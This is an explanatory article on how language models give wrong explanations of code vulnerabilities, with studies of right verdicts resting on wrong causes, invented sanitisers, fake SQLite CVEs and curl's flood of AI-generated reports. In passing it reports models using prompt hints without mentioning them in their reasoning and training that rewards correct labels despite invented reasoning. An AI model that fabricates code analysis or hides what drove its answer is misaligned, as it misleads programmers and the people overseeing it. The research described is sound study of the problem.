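# Hallucination in code-reasoning models: how wrong explanations of program behaviour arise, spread through training data, and are checked

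## What a hallucinated explanation of code is

A hallucinated explanation of code is a language model's incorrect description of how a program behaves. It may mention a call that the code never makes or a safety check that is not there. Programmers and security analysts now ask language models whether a piece of code is safe and why, so an answer usually includes a verdict ("vulnerable" or "safe") and an explanation. A model can get the verdict right and the explanation wrong, and accuracy scores miss this error because they count only verdicts. Most research on the problem concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit, because programmers use explanations of them to decide what to repair.

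### How data moves through a program

Judging such an explanation takes a few ideas from program analysis. The C code below illustrates them, following the pattern of a sample that *Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs* (Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues, 2014) uses for the same purpose.

```c
int n = read_request();    /* a number from the network */
if (n < MAX) {
    int size = 2 * n;
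    copy_bytes(size);      /* writes size bytes to a buffer */
}
```

Data flow is the path a value takes through a program. Here the value goes from `read_request` into `n`, then into `size`, then into `copy_bytes`. Control flow is the order in which statements run and the conditions under which they run. Here the copy happens only when `n` is below `MAX`.

The call to `read_request` is a source, a point where untrusted data enters the program, because a stranger on the network picks the number. The call to `copy_bytes` is a sink, a point where such data can do harm, because a number that is too large makes it write past the end of the buffer. Code that checks or cleans the data in between is a sanitiser. The documentation of Semgrep, a tool that searches programs for dangerous routes, gives an example with two routes from the same kind of source to the same kind of sink. Only one passes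 through a sanitiser, and Semgrep reports the other.

The comparison `n < MAX` may not prevent a buffer overrun, even though it looks like a sanitiser. If `MAX` is 100 and the buffer holds 100 bytes, an `n` of 99 passes the comparison, `size` becomes 198, and the copy overruns the buffer. An explanation that mentions a bounds check on the input would be true but misleading, and one that mentions a bounds check on `size` would be false.

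The doubling also shows why analysts distinguish two ways of following data. GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, part of the manual for the code-query tool CodeQL, illustrates them with the assignment `y = x + 1`. Ordinary data flow analysis tracks a value only as long as it stays the same, so it highlights `x` but not `y`. Taint tracking also follows values derived from an untrusted one, so it includes `y`, and most claims about vulnerabilities are about this kind of flow.

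### Reading a program and running it

Static analysis examines a program's text and structure without running it. It commonly begins with a syntax tree, which records how statements and expressions nest. In the snippet, the `if` statement contains a comparison and a block of two statements. The tree does not explicitly show the order in which statements run or where a value came from. A control flow graph shows the order, and a dependence graph links each statement to the statements and conditions that influence it.

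Yamaguchi and colleagues merged the three into one structure, the code property graph. This works because every statement and condition has a node in each of the three, so a search can follow a data-flow link to a node and then a control-flow link away from it. An analyst can then write a query for a whole pattern, such as every copy whose length comes from network input and is not compared with anything on the way. Yamaguchi and colleagues used such queries to find 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Joern's *Code Property Graph* documents an open tool that builds these graphs for several programming languages, with nodes for things like methods and variables, and labelled links for the relations between them.

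Static analysis has blind spots that limit what anyone can check. GitHub lists several: an analyser cannot follow data through a library function whose source code is unavailable, some behaviour depends on run-time conditions, and two names may refer to the same memory (aliasing), so that a write through one changes the value read through the other. Analysers also raise false alarms, which *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from hallucinated reports. A conventional false alarm comes from applying a cautious rule with too little context. A hallucinated report is harder to dismiss at a glance because it reads like a careful argument, even though it has no execution path behind it.

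An execution trace records the steps a program took when it ran and the values its variables held, for example that `n` was 7, the comparison was true, and `size` became 14. The record is exact but covers only one run, and a run with `n` at 99 would look quite different.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of software flaw by number, and the CVE register lists individual cases. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a specific flaw in a specific product receives a CVE identifier once it is publicly known. Each vulnerability has one record in the register, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. The type that matters most below is CWE-416, use-after-free, in which a program frees a block of memory, handing it back for other uses, but keeps using it. MITRE, which publishes the CWE, points out that the memory may by then belong to another part of the program.

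### Where written explanations come from, and where they go

Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, informs the reader and is also used as training material. Developers collect traces from a large model, the teacher, and train a smaller and cheaper model, the student, on them, a process called distillation.

The usual technique is supervised fine-tuning. The developer takes a model that has already had its general training, the student, and trains it further on examples that each pair a piece of code *c* with a teacher's written answer, made of tokens (words or word fragments) *t*₁ to *t*ₙ. Training adjusts the student to minimize −Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *c*, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁), so the student learns to assign high probability to each next token of the teacher's answer. The sum does not depend on whether the answer is true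 of the code, so training penalizes the student in the same way for failing to reproduce an invented check as for failing to reproduce a real one.

In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, the model writes its own answers, a fixed procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond True or False* that training for vulnerability detection typically rewards the correct label, not the correct analysis. An answer with the correct label and an imaginary data path then receives the full reward.

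### A right verdict with the wrong bug

Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give a compact example, which they use to introduce a system for auditing explanations. The program keeps a cache, a store of entries that it can look up by key. Each entry `e` has a name, `e->name`, and a counter, `e->refs`, of how many users the entry still has. One function evicts an entry:

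1. It looks up the entry `e` for the given key, and stops if there is none.
2. It calls `cache_remove`. A comment beside this call reads "removes entry e". The comment is stale: `cache_remove` takes the key out of the index and leaves the entry itself in memory.
3. It lowers the counter `e->refs` by one. If the counter has reached zero, it frees `e->name` and then `e`.
4. It passes `e->name` to a logging function, `audit_log`.

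The function contains a use-after-free because, when the counter reaches zero, step 3 frees the name and step 4 reads it. A language model, asked to find and explain the vulnerability, correctly identified a use-after-free but put it in the wrong place. Its explanation wrongly stated that `cache_remove` frees `e`, so that the next operation, reading `e->refs`, touches freed memory. A second model, asked to grade the explanation, followed the same comment and missed the error.

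This explanation is close to useless to a programmer, although it counts as a success by the usual measure because the function is vulnerable and the type of weakness is right. Someone who trusted it would probably move the counter read before the call to `cache_remove`, and `audit_log` would still read freed memory.

The explanation also omits the two operations in step 3 that free something. Listing them would have exposed a problem in the explanation. If `cache_remove` had already freed `e`, step 3 would free it a second time, which is a different weakness (CWE-415, double free).

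### What can be wrong with an explanation

The word "hallucination" covers several faults that call for different checks.

The most obvious kind of hallucination is a claim that the code contradicts. One example is the claim that `cache_remove` frees the entry, when the function's implementation does not free it. Hu and colleagues classify this claim as an unsupported assumption, which it also is, because the model took it from a comment. Another of their examples is an explanation in which the program takes its error path when a pointer is not null, although the condition in the source requires the pointer to be null.

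Other claims concern code outside the model's input. Hu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 about a function named `disk_seqf_stop`, and its answer was that the function is safe because, by an accepted kernel convention, callers always pass it a valid argument. This may be true, but the input was only a slice of the project and didn't contain enough code to confirm or refute it. The fault is therefore in presenting a guess as an established fact, rather than in making a false claim. Whether a claim belongs in this category depends on how much code the model is given. If the input in the cache example had included the call to `cache_remove` but not the function's body, the claim would have belonged here, even though a reader with the whole repository could still have refuted it.

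An omission, such as the missing frees in the cache example, is harder to notice because it leaves no false sentence in the explanation. A reader who checks the explanation sentence by sentence will miss the omission, and has to read the code separately to see what should have been mentioned. Any readable explanation leaves out most of the program, so an omission counts only when the missing step affects the verdict, as a call to `free` between two uses of the same pointer does.

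Finally, an explanation can contradict itself. In another answer about `disk_seqf_stop`, Claude Sonnet 5 recorded that a variable became null and, in the next step, that the program dereferenced it, but then marked the function as free of null-pointer errors. A reader can see this contradiction without the source code.

Hu and colleagues divide such faults into failures of code adherence and failures of internal consistency. An explanation fails on adherence if it makes a claim that the supplied code doesn't support, and they count omissions as adherence failures too. It fails on consistency if its steps contradict one another or don't lead to the verdict. The cache explanation fails only on adherence, because if `cache_remove` did free the entry, reading the counter next would indeed be a use-after-free. An explanation whose steps are all accurate but which ends in the opposite verdict fails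 only on consistency. The two categories are not always easy to separate. Hu and colleagues classify alias errors as consistency failures, for example when a model marks one pointer as freed but treats a second pointer to the same memory as still valid, yet one generally has to read the code to know that the two pointers share that memory.

Neither test needs a reference answer, but an explanation can do fairly well on both and still name the wrong bug. Lu and colleagues show a function in which a call to `strncpy`, a routine for copying text, reads past the end of its data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable, but it blamed a later call to `sprintf` and praised the use of `strncpy` as "good practice". `sprintf` does in general write without checking bounds, but that was not the flaw in question. To catch such errors, Lu and colleagues compare the model's stated cause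 with a reference account of the real one, drawn from sources such as the fix and the developers' discussion. By that standard, 30.3% of the correct verdicts in their study rested on wrong reasoning.

### Two neighbouring problems

Research on "code hallucination" often concerns model-written code that relies on things that do not exist, rather than wrong explanations of code. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 models for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a JavaScript package that nobody has published, and 16 responded as if it existed. One supplied installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip. They distinguish such inventions from ordinary bugs by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without replacing what it relies on. An attacker can exploit an invented package name by registering it and waiting for someone to install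 the package. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) found that invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions in five models released between October 2025 and March 2026.

An invented package is an error about the world that a query to the package registry will usually expose, whereas an invented data path is an error about code the user has supplied, and no registry lists the paths of a private program. *PackMonitor* (2026) classifies invented packages as factuality hallucinations, as distinct from faithfulness hallucinations, in which the output departs from the material in the prompt. The two problems overlap in 43% of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues collected, where the code compiled and ran and only the comments or the accompanying explanation were false. In those cases, however, the model was describing code it had just written in response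 to an impossible request, not code the user had supplied.

The word "faithful" has a second meaning in research on reasoning traces, where it usually means that the trace matches the model's own computation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), for example, treats faithfulness as a relation between the model's internal states and the visible text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments that give good reason to doubt the match. Researchers put a hint in the question, and models frequently used the hint to answer without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Position* (2026) describes a way to test for the match by changing the features of the input that were decisive according to the trace and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the trace implies.

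Whether a trace is true of the code is a separate question from whether it accurately reports the model's reasoning. In the cache example, the model may well have relied on the stale comment to reach its verdict, in which case its explanation reported its reasoning accurately but described the program wrongly. A model could also recognise a famous bug from its training data and write a correct account of the code that played no part in its verdict.

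## How often correct verdicts rest on wrong explanations

To count correct verdicts that rest on wrong explanations, researchers need to know what is wrong with each piece of code, and public vulnerability records usually contain too little detail for this. In a study that first appeared in February 2026, Lu and colleagues therefore established the cause of each vulnerability before testing any model.

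### Grading explanations against known causes

The test draws on three merged collections of real vulnerabilities, and GPT-5 wrote the reference account of each one's cause. A model's account is a weak standard for grading other models, so the test includes only vulnerabilities whose causes people had checked. Two of the authors worked out the causes of 100 randomly selected cases without seeing GPT-5's accounts, and reached the same conclusion as GPT-5 every time. The reviewers also settled 14 cases that GPT-5 had flagged for thin or conflicting evidence, and discarded 80 more that they could not settle.

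The resulting 114 vulnerabilities cover 26 CWE types. Each vulnerability is paired with its repaired version, so the test has 228 samples.

The test covered ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. Six were standard models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4), and four were reasoning models, which write out a reasoning trace before answering (QwQ 32B, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4). Along with each sample, the models received related code from the same project, including the functions that call it, up to three levels away, and the definitions of its data types. With the basic prompt, they had to say whether the code was vulnerable and why. With the guided prompt, they had to say whether it had a flaw of a specific CWE type. Running all ten models with both prompts on 228 samples produced 4,560 answers.

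GPT-5 then compared the cause in each answer with the reference cause. Human reviewers checked 400 of these comparisons and mostly agreed with GPT-5. An answer failed if it gave a different cause, pointed to the wrong variable, function, path or check, left out an essential link, or offered only generalities. The earlier explanation that blamed `sprintf` and praised the faulty `strncpy` call would fail for pointing to the wrong function.

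This grading can be too lenient or too strict. An answer that named the right cause passed even if some of the steps leading to it were wrong, so invented details that didn't change the stated cause weren't counted. A function may also contain a second flaw that nobody has recorded, and a model that correctly described that flaw instead would fail.

### What the 30.3% includes

The ten models gave 2,394 correct verdicts but named the wrong cause in 725 of them (30.3%). The rate was 34.6% under the basic prompt (406 of 1,172) and 26.1% under the guided prompt (319 of 1,222). Grok 4, one of the strongest models in the group, named the wrong cause in 39 of its 128 correct verdicts under the basic prompt (30.5%), only a little better than the average for that prompt.

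The denominator of the 30.3% figure includes correct "safe" verdicts on repaired code as well as correct "vulnerable" verdicts. A "safe" verdict has no flaw to explain, so a wrong explanation there presumably misstates why the code is safe, for example by crediting a check unrelated to the fix. For someone who receives a bug report, a more useful figure is the share of correctly flagged vulnerabilities that the model explains wrongly. Lu and colleagues do not give that share for the ten models together, but it is much higher than 30.3% for at least Llama 3.1 8B. Under the basic prompt, that model flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions and gave the right cause for fewer than 10%, so more than seven in eight of its correct alarms had a wrong explanation.

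Only 2,394 of the 4,560 verdicts (52.5%) were correct, and random guessing would get about 50% because half of the samples are vulnerable. Many of the correct verdicts were probably lucky guesses, which are likely to have wrong explanations. This alone makes it a mistake to apply the 30.3% to a model that is much better at detection.

The gap also appears in F1 scores, the usual measure of detection. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of a model's alarms that are right and recall *R* is the share of vulnerable functions that it flags. Lu and colleagues calculated F1 from the verdicts alone and then calculated a "reasoning F1", which counts a vulnerable function as found only if the model also gives the right cause. They were more lenient with repaired code, and did not count a false alarm when a model flagged it but described the fix correctly.

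Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had detection F1 scores of around 60% to 65%, and reasoning F1 scores of about 29% to 50% depending on the model and prompt. The detection scores are no better than the 67% that a program would get by labelling every function in this test set vulnerable, which would give it a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. That program's reasoning F1 would be zero.

Naming the weakness type in the prompt helped much more with some types than with others. For null-pointer dereferences (CWE-476), the share of answers with a wrong cause fell from 72.5% to 52.0%. For out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787), it fell only from 61.9% to 60.9%. These shares cover all answers, including those with wrong verdicts, and are based on just 10 and 16 vulnerabilities, respectively.

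### Testing the vulnerable and repaired versions together

A patch often changes only a line or two, so a model that judges code by its general look will tend to give the vulnerable and repaired versions the same verdict. To catch this, the pair test requires a model to give the right cause for the vulnerable version and recognise that the repaired version is safe. Every model did badly, and even Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 passed fewer than 30% of pairs.

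Lu and colleagues take this to mean that a model which has correctly identified a vulnerability fails to understand the fix more than 70% of the time, but the true rate could be lower because the failed pairs include those in which the model misunderstood the vulnerable version. Reasoning scores also dropped when the researchers rewrote code without changing its behaviour, which is further evidence that the models relied on surface features.

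All of these models answered once, from a fixed selection of code. In an exploratory experiment, Lu and colleagues tried two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which could search the repository. The agents reached reasoning F1 scores of 78.48% and 81.40%.

These scores may come from a different test than the 29% to 50% above, so the two sets may not be comparable. For their later experiments, Lu and colleagues switched to 114 code samples from SVEN, a 2023 collection of vulnerable and repaired functions, but they do not specify which samples the agents received. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 69.57% on the SVEN samples with a plain prompt and no tools. If the agents worked on the same samples, they scored about 9 to 12 points higher, which is still a real improvement and fits the idea that some wrong explanations come from missing context.

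### Twelve ways to get the cause wrong

Two of the authors read a sample of 400 answers to find out what goes wrong. GPT-5 had marked half of the answers as giving the wrong cause. The two readers identified twelve types of failure in the faulty answers and sorted them into four groups.

| Group | Type of failure | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Wrong focus | Analyses code that has nothing to do with the flaw |
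| Code structure and meaning | Data flow | Loses track of a value, or overlooks a step that cleans it |
| | Control flow | Misjudges which branches run or when a loop ends |
| | Logic within a function | Misreads a local calculation or operation |
| | Logic across functions | Misreads a call, or an interaction with threads, files or memory |
| Reasoning | Incomplete evidence | Ignores a check that would refute the conclusion |
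| | Spurious cause | Mistakes a superficial feature for the cause |
| | Flawed premise | Assumes something untrue about the environment, an interface or the origin of data |
| | Contradiction | Makes statements that conflict with each other |
| Text generation | Hallucination | Invents variables, calls or dependencies |
| | Over-inference | Builds a practically impossible attack from weak clues |
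| | Redundancy | Adds repetitive or generic material |

GPT-5 then sorted all 2,846 answers with a wrong cause into these types, and could assign more than one type to an answer. Errors in reading code and in reasoning were the most common for every model. For example, DeepSeek-V3's answers relied on incomplete evidence 109 times, and Claude Sonnet 4's misread logic within a function 66 times. Outright inventions were less common, and Grok 4's answers contained 21 of them.

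These types of mistake often occur together. A model that misreads a branch condition may then ignore a check inside that branch and reach a conclusion that would follow if its first reading were correct. Adding up the counts therefore doesn't give the number of faulty answers, and the counts don't show which mistake came first.

### An audit of 64 use-after-free pairs

Hu and colleagues tested newer models on a narrower problem. They asked GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemma 4 26B and Claude Sonnet 5 to analyse all 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions in SVEN that involve a use-after-free. Two human security experts checked every answer for the correct verdict and type of weakness, the accuracy of any outside knowledge the model cited, such as an earlier CVE, and whether the explanation stayed within the code the model had received.

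| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 4 26B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 60% | 59% | 46% | 59% |
| Recall for the correct weakness type | 16% | 13% | 3% | 13% |
| False alarms | 49% | 38% | 74% | 46% |
| Pairs with both versions flagged | 44% | 33% | 58% | 42% |
| Answers citing outside knowledge | 2% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Cited outside claims that were wrong | too few to count | none cited | none cited | 61% |
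| Answers with unverifiable claims | 19% | 28% | 22% | 34% |

The verdicts are again not far from chance, although the models are more recent. If the false-alarm rate refers to the 64 repaired functions, the models must have flagged between 56% and 69% of the vulnerable ones. They named use-after-free in only 3% to 16%. On that reading, roughly three-quarters or more of their correct alarms named some other weakness.

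That is far above 30.3%, but it measures something slightly different. A use-after-free can result from a race between two threads or from a reference-counting mistake, and a model that reported the race might have found the right bug but classified it under a different number. Some of these answers may therefore have been more useful than the recall figures suggest.

In the pair test, GPT-5.5 flagged about 69% of the vulnerable functions. It flagged both the vulnerable and repaired versions in 44% of the pairs, so it got both verdicts right in about 25%. Gemma got both right in about 8% of pairs, and the other two models in between 22% and 23%. These rates are based only on the verdicts, whereas Lu and colleagues also required correct explanations.

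In the table by Hu and colleagues, only Claude Sonnet 5 frequently cited outside knowledge, such as CVEs, bug reports or conventions, and 61% of those claims were wrong. GPT-5.5 cited outside knowledge in 2% of its answers, and the other two models never did. This doesn't match the text, where Hu and colleagues write that models frequently cite such knowledge and that the claims were wrong 55% to 61% of the time. No model in the table has an error rate of 55%. If each answer in which Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge contained one such claim, about 27% of all its answers included a false one.

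All four models made unverifiable claims, in 19% to 34% of their answers. These are claims about functions the model could not see or about a project's usual practices, like the earlier claim about callers of `disk_seqf_stop`.

Hu and colleagues state in their abstract that approximately 60% of correct vulnerability verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. This figure is hard to derive from their table, which doesn't separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. For Claude Sonnet 5, adding the 27% and the 34% gives 61%, if the two groups of answers don't overlap, but the same sum is no more than 28% for each of the other three models. The rate among correct verdicts could be higher, but the published percentages don't establish that. The discussion of pairs also doesn't match the table. It reports that models flagged both versions in up to 80% of cases, while the highest figure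 in the table is 58%. The individual rows are therefore safer to cite than the 60% figure.

### Why the two studies differ on fabrication

Lu and colleagues conclude that models mostly stay faithful to the code they are given, because the models seldom invent names or calls. Hu and colleagues, however, treat fabrication as a central problem. The two groups disagree largely because they count different things.

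Lu and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean something with no counterpart in the code, such as a variable that does not exist. The false claim in the cache example, that `cache_remove` frees the entry, would probably not qualify, because the function and the entry are both real. It would fit better under misread logic across functions, or under flawed premises. Hu and colleagues, however, use that claim as their leading example of a hallucinated explanation. Similarly, a claim that a function sanitises data is a hallucination by either standard if the function does not exist, but if it exists and sanitises nothing, Lu and colleagues would more likely class the mistake as a data-flow error.

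The two studies also examined different sets of answers. The twelve types cover only answers that give the wrong cause, so the counts would leave out an answer that found the right bug but cited a nonexistent CVE as support. The experts who worked with Hu and colleagues examined every answer and recorded unverifiable claims as well as false ones.

The input probably mattered too. Lu and colleagues supplied calling functions, called functions, types and global variables, while Hu and colleagues supplied a slice of the project, typically a few key functions. Without information about what a called function does, a model has to guess or report that the information is missing. Neither study varied the amount of context alone, so the studies don't show how much of the difference it accounts for.

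The broader definition counts any statement about the code that the code contradicts or does not support as a hallucination, so it includes many of the data-flow and control-flow errors in the first study. The narrower definition is still useful because a search of the source code is enough to show that a function does not exist, while a wrong claim about a real function takes more work to refute.

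### Invented vulnerabilities in the public register

In July 2026, someone published a batch of security advisories in a newly created GitHub repository, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database engine. The advisories had CVE numbers, and the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores to CVE records, rated several as critical. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports that the software security company JFrog compared the advisories with the source code and found that, of 55 from the same GitHub account, 54 were complete fabrications. The other described a real bug, but its CVE record contained unverified details.

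Berger gives details for six of the SQLite advisories, and their errors are of several kinds:

- One describes a use-after-free in SQLite 3.41.0 that involves a function called `exprComputeOperands`. SQLite's developers added that function in 2025, long after that version. The routine that supposedly frees the memory only puts register numbers back on a list for reuse.
- Another credits version 3.51.3 with a fix in the file `expr.c`, which did not change between 3.51.2 and 3.51.3.
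- A third places a flaw at lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706 lines.
- In a fourth, the program supposedly reads a pointer after freeing what it points to. The real code sets that pointer to zero in the very next statement.

The first three are inventions that a reader can catch with a search or a line count. The last is closer to the errors in the laboratory studies, because the function is real and someone has to read the surrounding code to see that the claim is false.

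JFrog also ran the attack examples from the six advisories on the official SQLite releases, using a tool that detects memory errors. None of them triggered a fault, and some were not valid input. The evidence that the advisories are false is therefore strong, but it is less certain that a language model wrote them, since the evidence for that is largely their style and the output of GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text. The figure of 54 out of 55 covers a single account, so it can't be used to estimate how common such reports are among CVEs in general.

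False records of this kind are easier to create than to remove. Berger points out that anyone can propose a CVE through MITRE's public form, and that no later stage requires a working demonstration of the flaw. Richard Hipp, SQLite's author, complained in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE accepts entries without validation but demands extensive validation before removing one. However, Coopersmith noted in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026) that MITRE appeared to have rejected this entire batch on the day JFrog published its analysis.

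### The end of curl's bug bounty

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool and library with billions of installations, had been receiving invented reports for much longer. From 2019 they paid people who found vulnerabilities. By mid-2025, about 20% of the reports were AI-generated junk and only around 5% were valid, according to Ding and colleagues. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, dissects one of the junk reports in his talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). He found that the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugger session offered as proof was made up.

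The curl project stopped paying for reports on January 31, 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg describes this as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The maintainers also moved their reporting to GitHub, found that this worked badly, and returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026).

The reports have since improved greatly. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk was no longer a problem. The share of reports that maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities had risen to about 15% or 16%, at least as high as in 2024, and reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. By October, almost all the invented reports had gone, although every recent report involved AI to some extent. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) describes the new reports as typically accurate but far too long, and says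 they often include code that reproduces the problem.

People who submitted whatever a model produced may have left when curl stopped paying for reports, so curl's figures alone are not enough to conclude that the models improved. But maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, which the end of curl's bounty can hardly explain. The reproducers probably helped too, because a person or an agent that has to make the program fail before reporting a bug will discard most imaginary paths. The fake SQLite advisories appeared months after curl's reports had improved, in a system that does not require reporters to make the program fail first.

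The remaining problem is mostly with verdicts. Models, like human reporters, still have trouble telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains of reports that depend on combinations of options nobody is likely to use. Because of the number of reports, the curl project decided to handle all but the most serious ones in public from October 26.

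The clearest figures come from *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for security flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. By that count, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but most overstated it. The maintainers had recently raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which accounts for some of the gap between claimed and confirmed vulnerabilities. They also judged whether a problem existed and did not grade every statement in the explanations.

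Three of the other four findings were not bugs. The fix proposed in the last one would have replaced curl's correct code with a version that introduced the vulnerability it was meant to prevent.

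## Why models invent data flows and sanitisers

Researchers have proposed several causes for invented claims about code. A model may not have the code it needs, it may treat names and familiar patterns as evidence of behaviour, it may lose track of how statements connect, or its training may have favoured confident answers over "cannot tell". A single wrong explanation often fits more than one of these causes. Most of the evidence comes from changing the code or the prompt and observing how the answers change. This can show what an answer depends on, but not what happens inside the model.

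### Code the model cannot see

Many vulnerabilities depend on code outside the function that contains them. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the bodies of 138 functions known to be vulnerable, each with a summary of the confirmed defect, and asked whether the body alone was enough to reach the right verdict. For 99 of the functions (71.7%), the model judged that it was not. The missing evidence was in a function that the vulnerable one calls in 60% of those cases, in a caller's checks in 19%, in type definitions or global constants in 13%, and at earlier points in the data flow in 8%.

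One of their examples is CVE-2022-21723, a flaw in PJSIP, a library for internet telephony. In simplified form, the function looks like this:

```c
int pj_scan_get_char(pj_scanner *scanner) {
    int chr = *scanner->curptr;   /* read one character */
    if (!chr) { /* report a syntax error */ return 0; }
    ++scanner->curptr;            /* move to the next one */
    /* skip any spaces */
    return chr;
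}
```

The `scanner` structure tracks the program's position in a text, and `curptr` points to the next character. The function reads that character, moves the pointer forward and returns the character. A caller parsing a malformed multipart message can push `curptr` past the end of the text. The function's first line then reads memory outside the text, which is an out-of-bounds read (CWE-125). The function looks harmless on its own because a reader needs two other pieces of code to see the bug: the structure's definition, which sets the bounds of the text, and the caller, which moves the pointer.

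A model that sees only this function can easily invent a sanitiser. The test `if (!chr)` resembles a check for the end of the text, because C marks the end of a string with a zero. The test does not prevent the flaw, because it runs after the read and the memory beyond the text may not contain a zero. A model could also correctly attribute the flaw to a careless caller, but without seeing the caller it would only be guessing.

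The 71.7% figure is based on the judgement of a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which knew what to look for because it was given a summary of the defect. A reader without that summary might need outside evidence even more often. The sample contains no safe functions. Most importantly, the figure measures how often evidence is missing, not how often models make something up in response.

*VULPO* (2025) describes a case in which a model found a bug only after it was given the missing code. In CVE-2025-21982, a Linux kernel function calls `devm_kasprintf` and uses the result without checking whether it is null. This is a bug because `devm_kasprintf` relies on another function that returns null when memory runs out, and so can return null itself. Qwen3-4B, a small model, consistently called such code safe when it saw only the calling function. It correctly identified the missing check once the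 prompt included the code of both helper functions.

### Leaks that nobody can confirm

Hu and colleagues found a similar problem with unreleased resources (CWE-772), where a program acquires something like a file handle and never releases it. In an experiment separate from their audit of 64 use-after-free pairs, they asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 26B, to record each operation and its effect in a fixed format. An automated checker then compared most of these records with the source code.

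The models flagged 75% of the functions with real leaks, their highest detection rate for any of the five weakness types in the experiment. They also flagged 73% of the safe functions, so they barely distinguished leaking functions from safe ones. A function is free of leaks only if every path out of it leads to a release, and some of those paths continue into code that the models did not have. When no release was visible, they tended to report a leak.

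Their records also contained release operations that were not in the source, such as a call to `nullify(image)`. The comparison found wrong operations, or real ones in the wrong order, in 58.2% of the records for unreleased resources and 38.6% of those for null-pointer dereferences. Hu and colleagues do not say how many of these errors were invented operations. The fixed format may have encouraged some of them, because it requires a complete sequence of steps even when the code contains only part of one.

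They attribute the difference to missing code, since a null-pointer error is usually visible within one function. That is plausible, but the two groups contain different functions, and the `devm_kasprintf` case shows that a null-pointer error can also depend on distant code. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) ran a cleaner test by showing models the same functions with and without the surrounding code, and found that the extra code did not consistently improve accuracy. Results for smaller models, especially GPT-4.1 Mini, varied a great deal with the context they received. The study scored only verdicts, so explanations could have improved without affecting its results.

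Missing context is therefore a good explanation for individual cases, such as the one in *VULPO*, but giving models more code does not reliably solve the problem. A model still has to find the relevant lines and read them correctly.

### Names and comments as evidence

Function names can mislead a model, just as the stale comment did in the cache example. If a program passes user input to a function called `clean_path` that only logs the input, a model that relies on the name will wrongly report the function as a sanitiser.

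*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) tested how names affect what models write about code. Misleading names lowered the quality of the answers and pulled them towards what the names suggested. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a single name in each piece of code and asked for a summary. Replacing a function's name harmed the summaries most, followed by parameters and then local variables. Function names appeared only 1.11 times per sample on average, so repetition does not explain the effect. The study describes its evidence about the model's internal mechanism as observational.

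*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading names also increased the number of high-confidence errors models made. The problems were concentrated in the renamed items, while the models' handling of program structure remained intact. Neither study examined explanations of vulnerabilities, but *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that text around the code, including the author's identity, the commit message and the verdict of an earlier analysis, can bias models' security verdicts.

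### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Lu and colleagues tested whether models that explain a program correctly still do so when its appearance changes. They took 100 programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of short synthetic programs with labelled flaws, and first removed obvious hints, such as comments reading "FLAW" and function names that revealed the answer. They then rewrote each program using a set of 26 transformations, such as renaming variables and inserting code that never runs, but kept the lines that caused the flaw the same. Every rewritten program had to compile, and two people checked that its meaning had not changed.

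The table gives each model's reasoning F1, the score that also requires the right cause, with the basic and guided prompts.

| Model | Basic prompt, original | Basic prompt, rewritten | Guided prompt, original | Guided prompt, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
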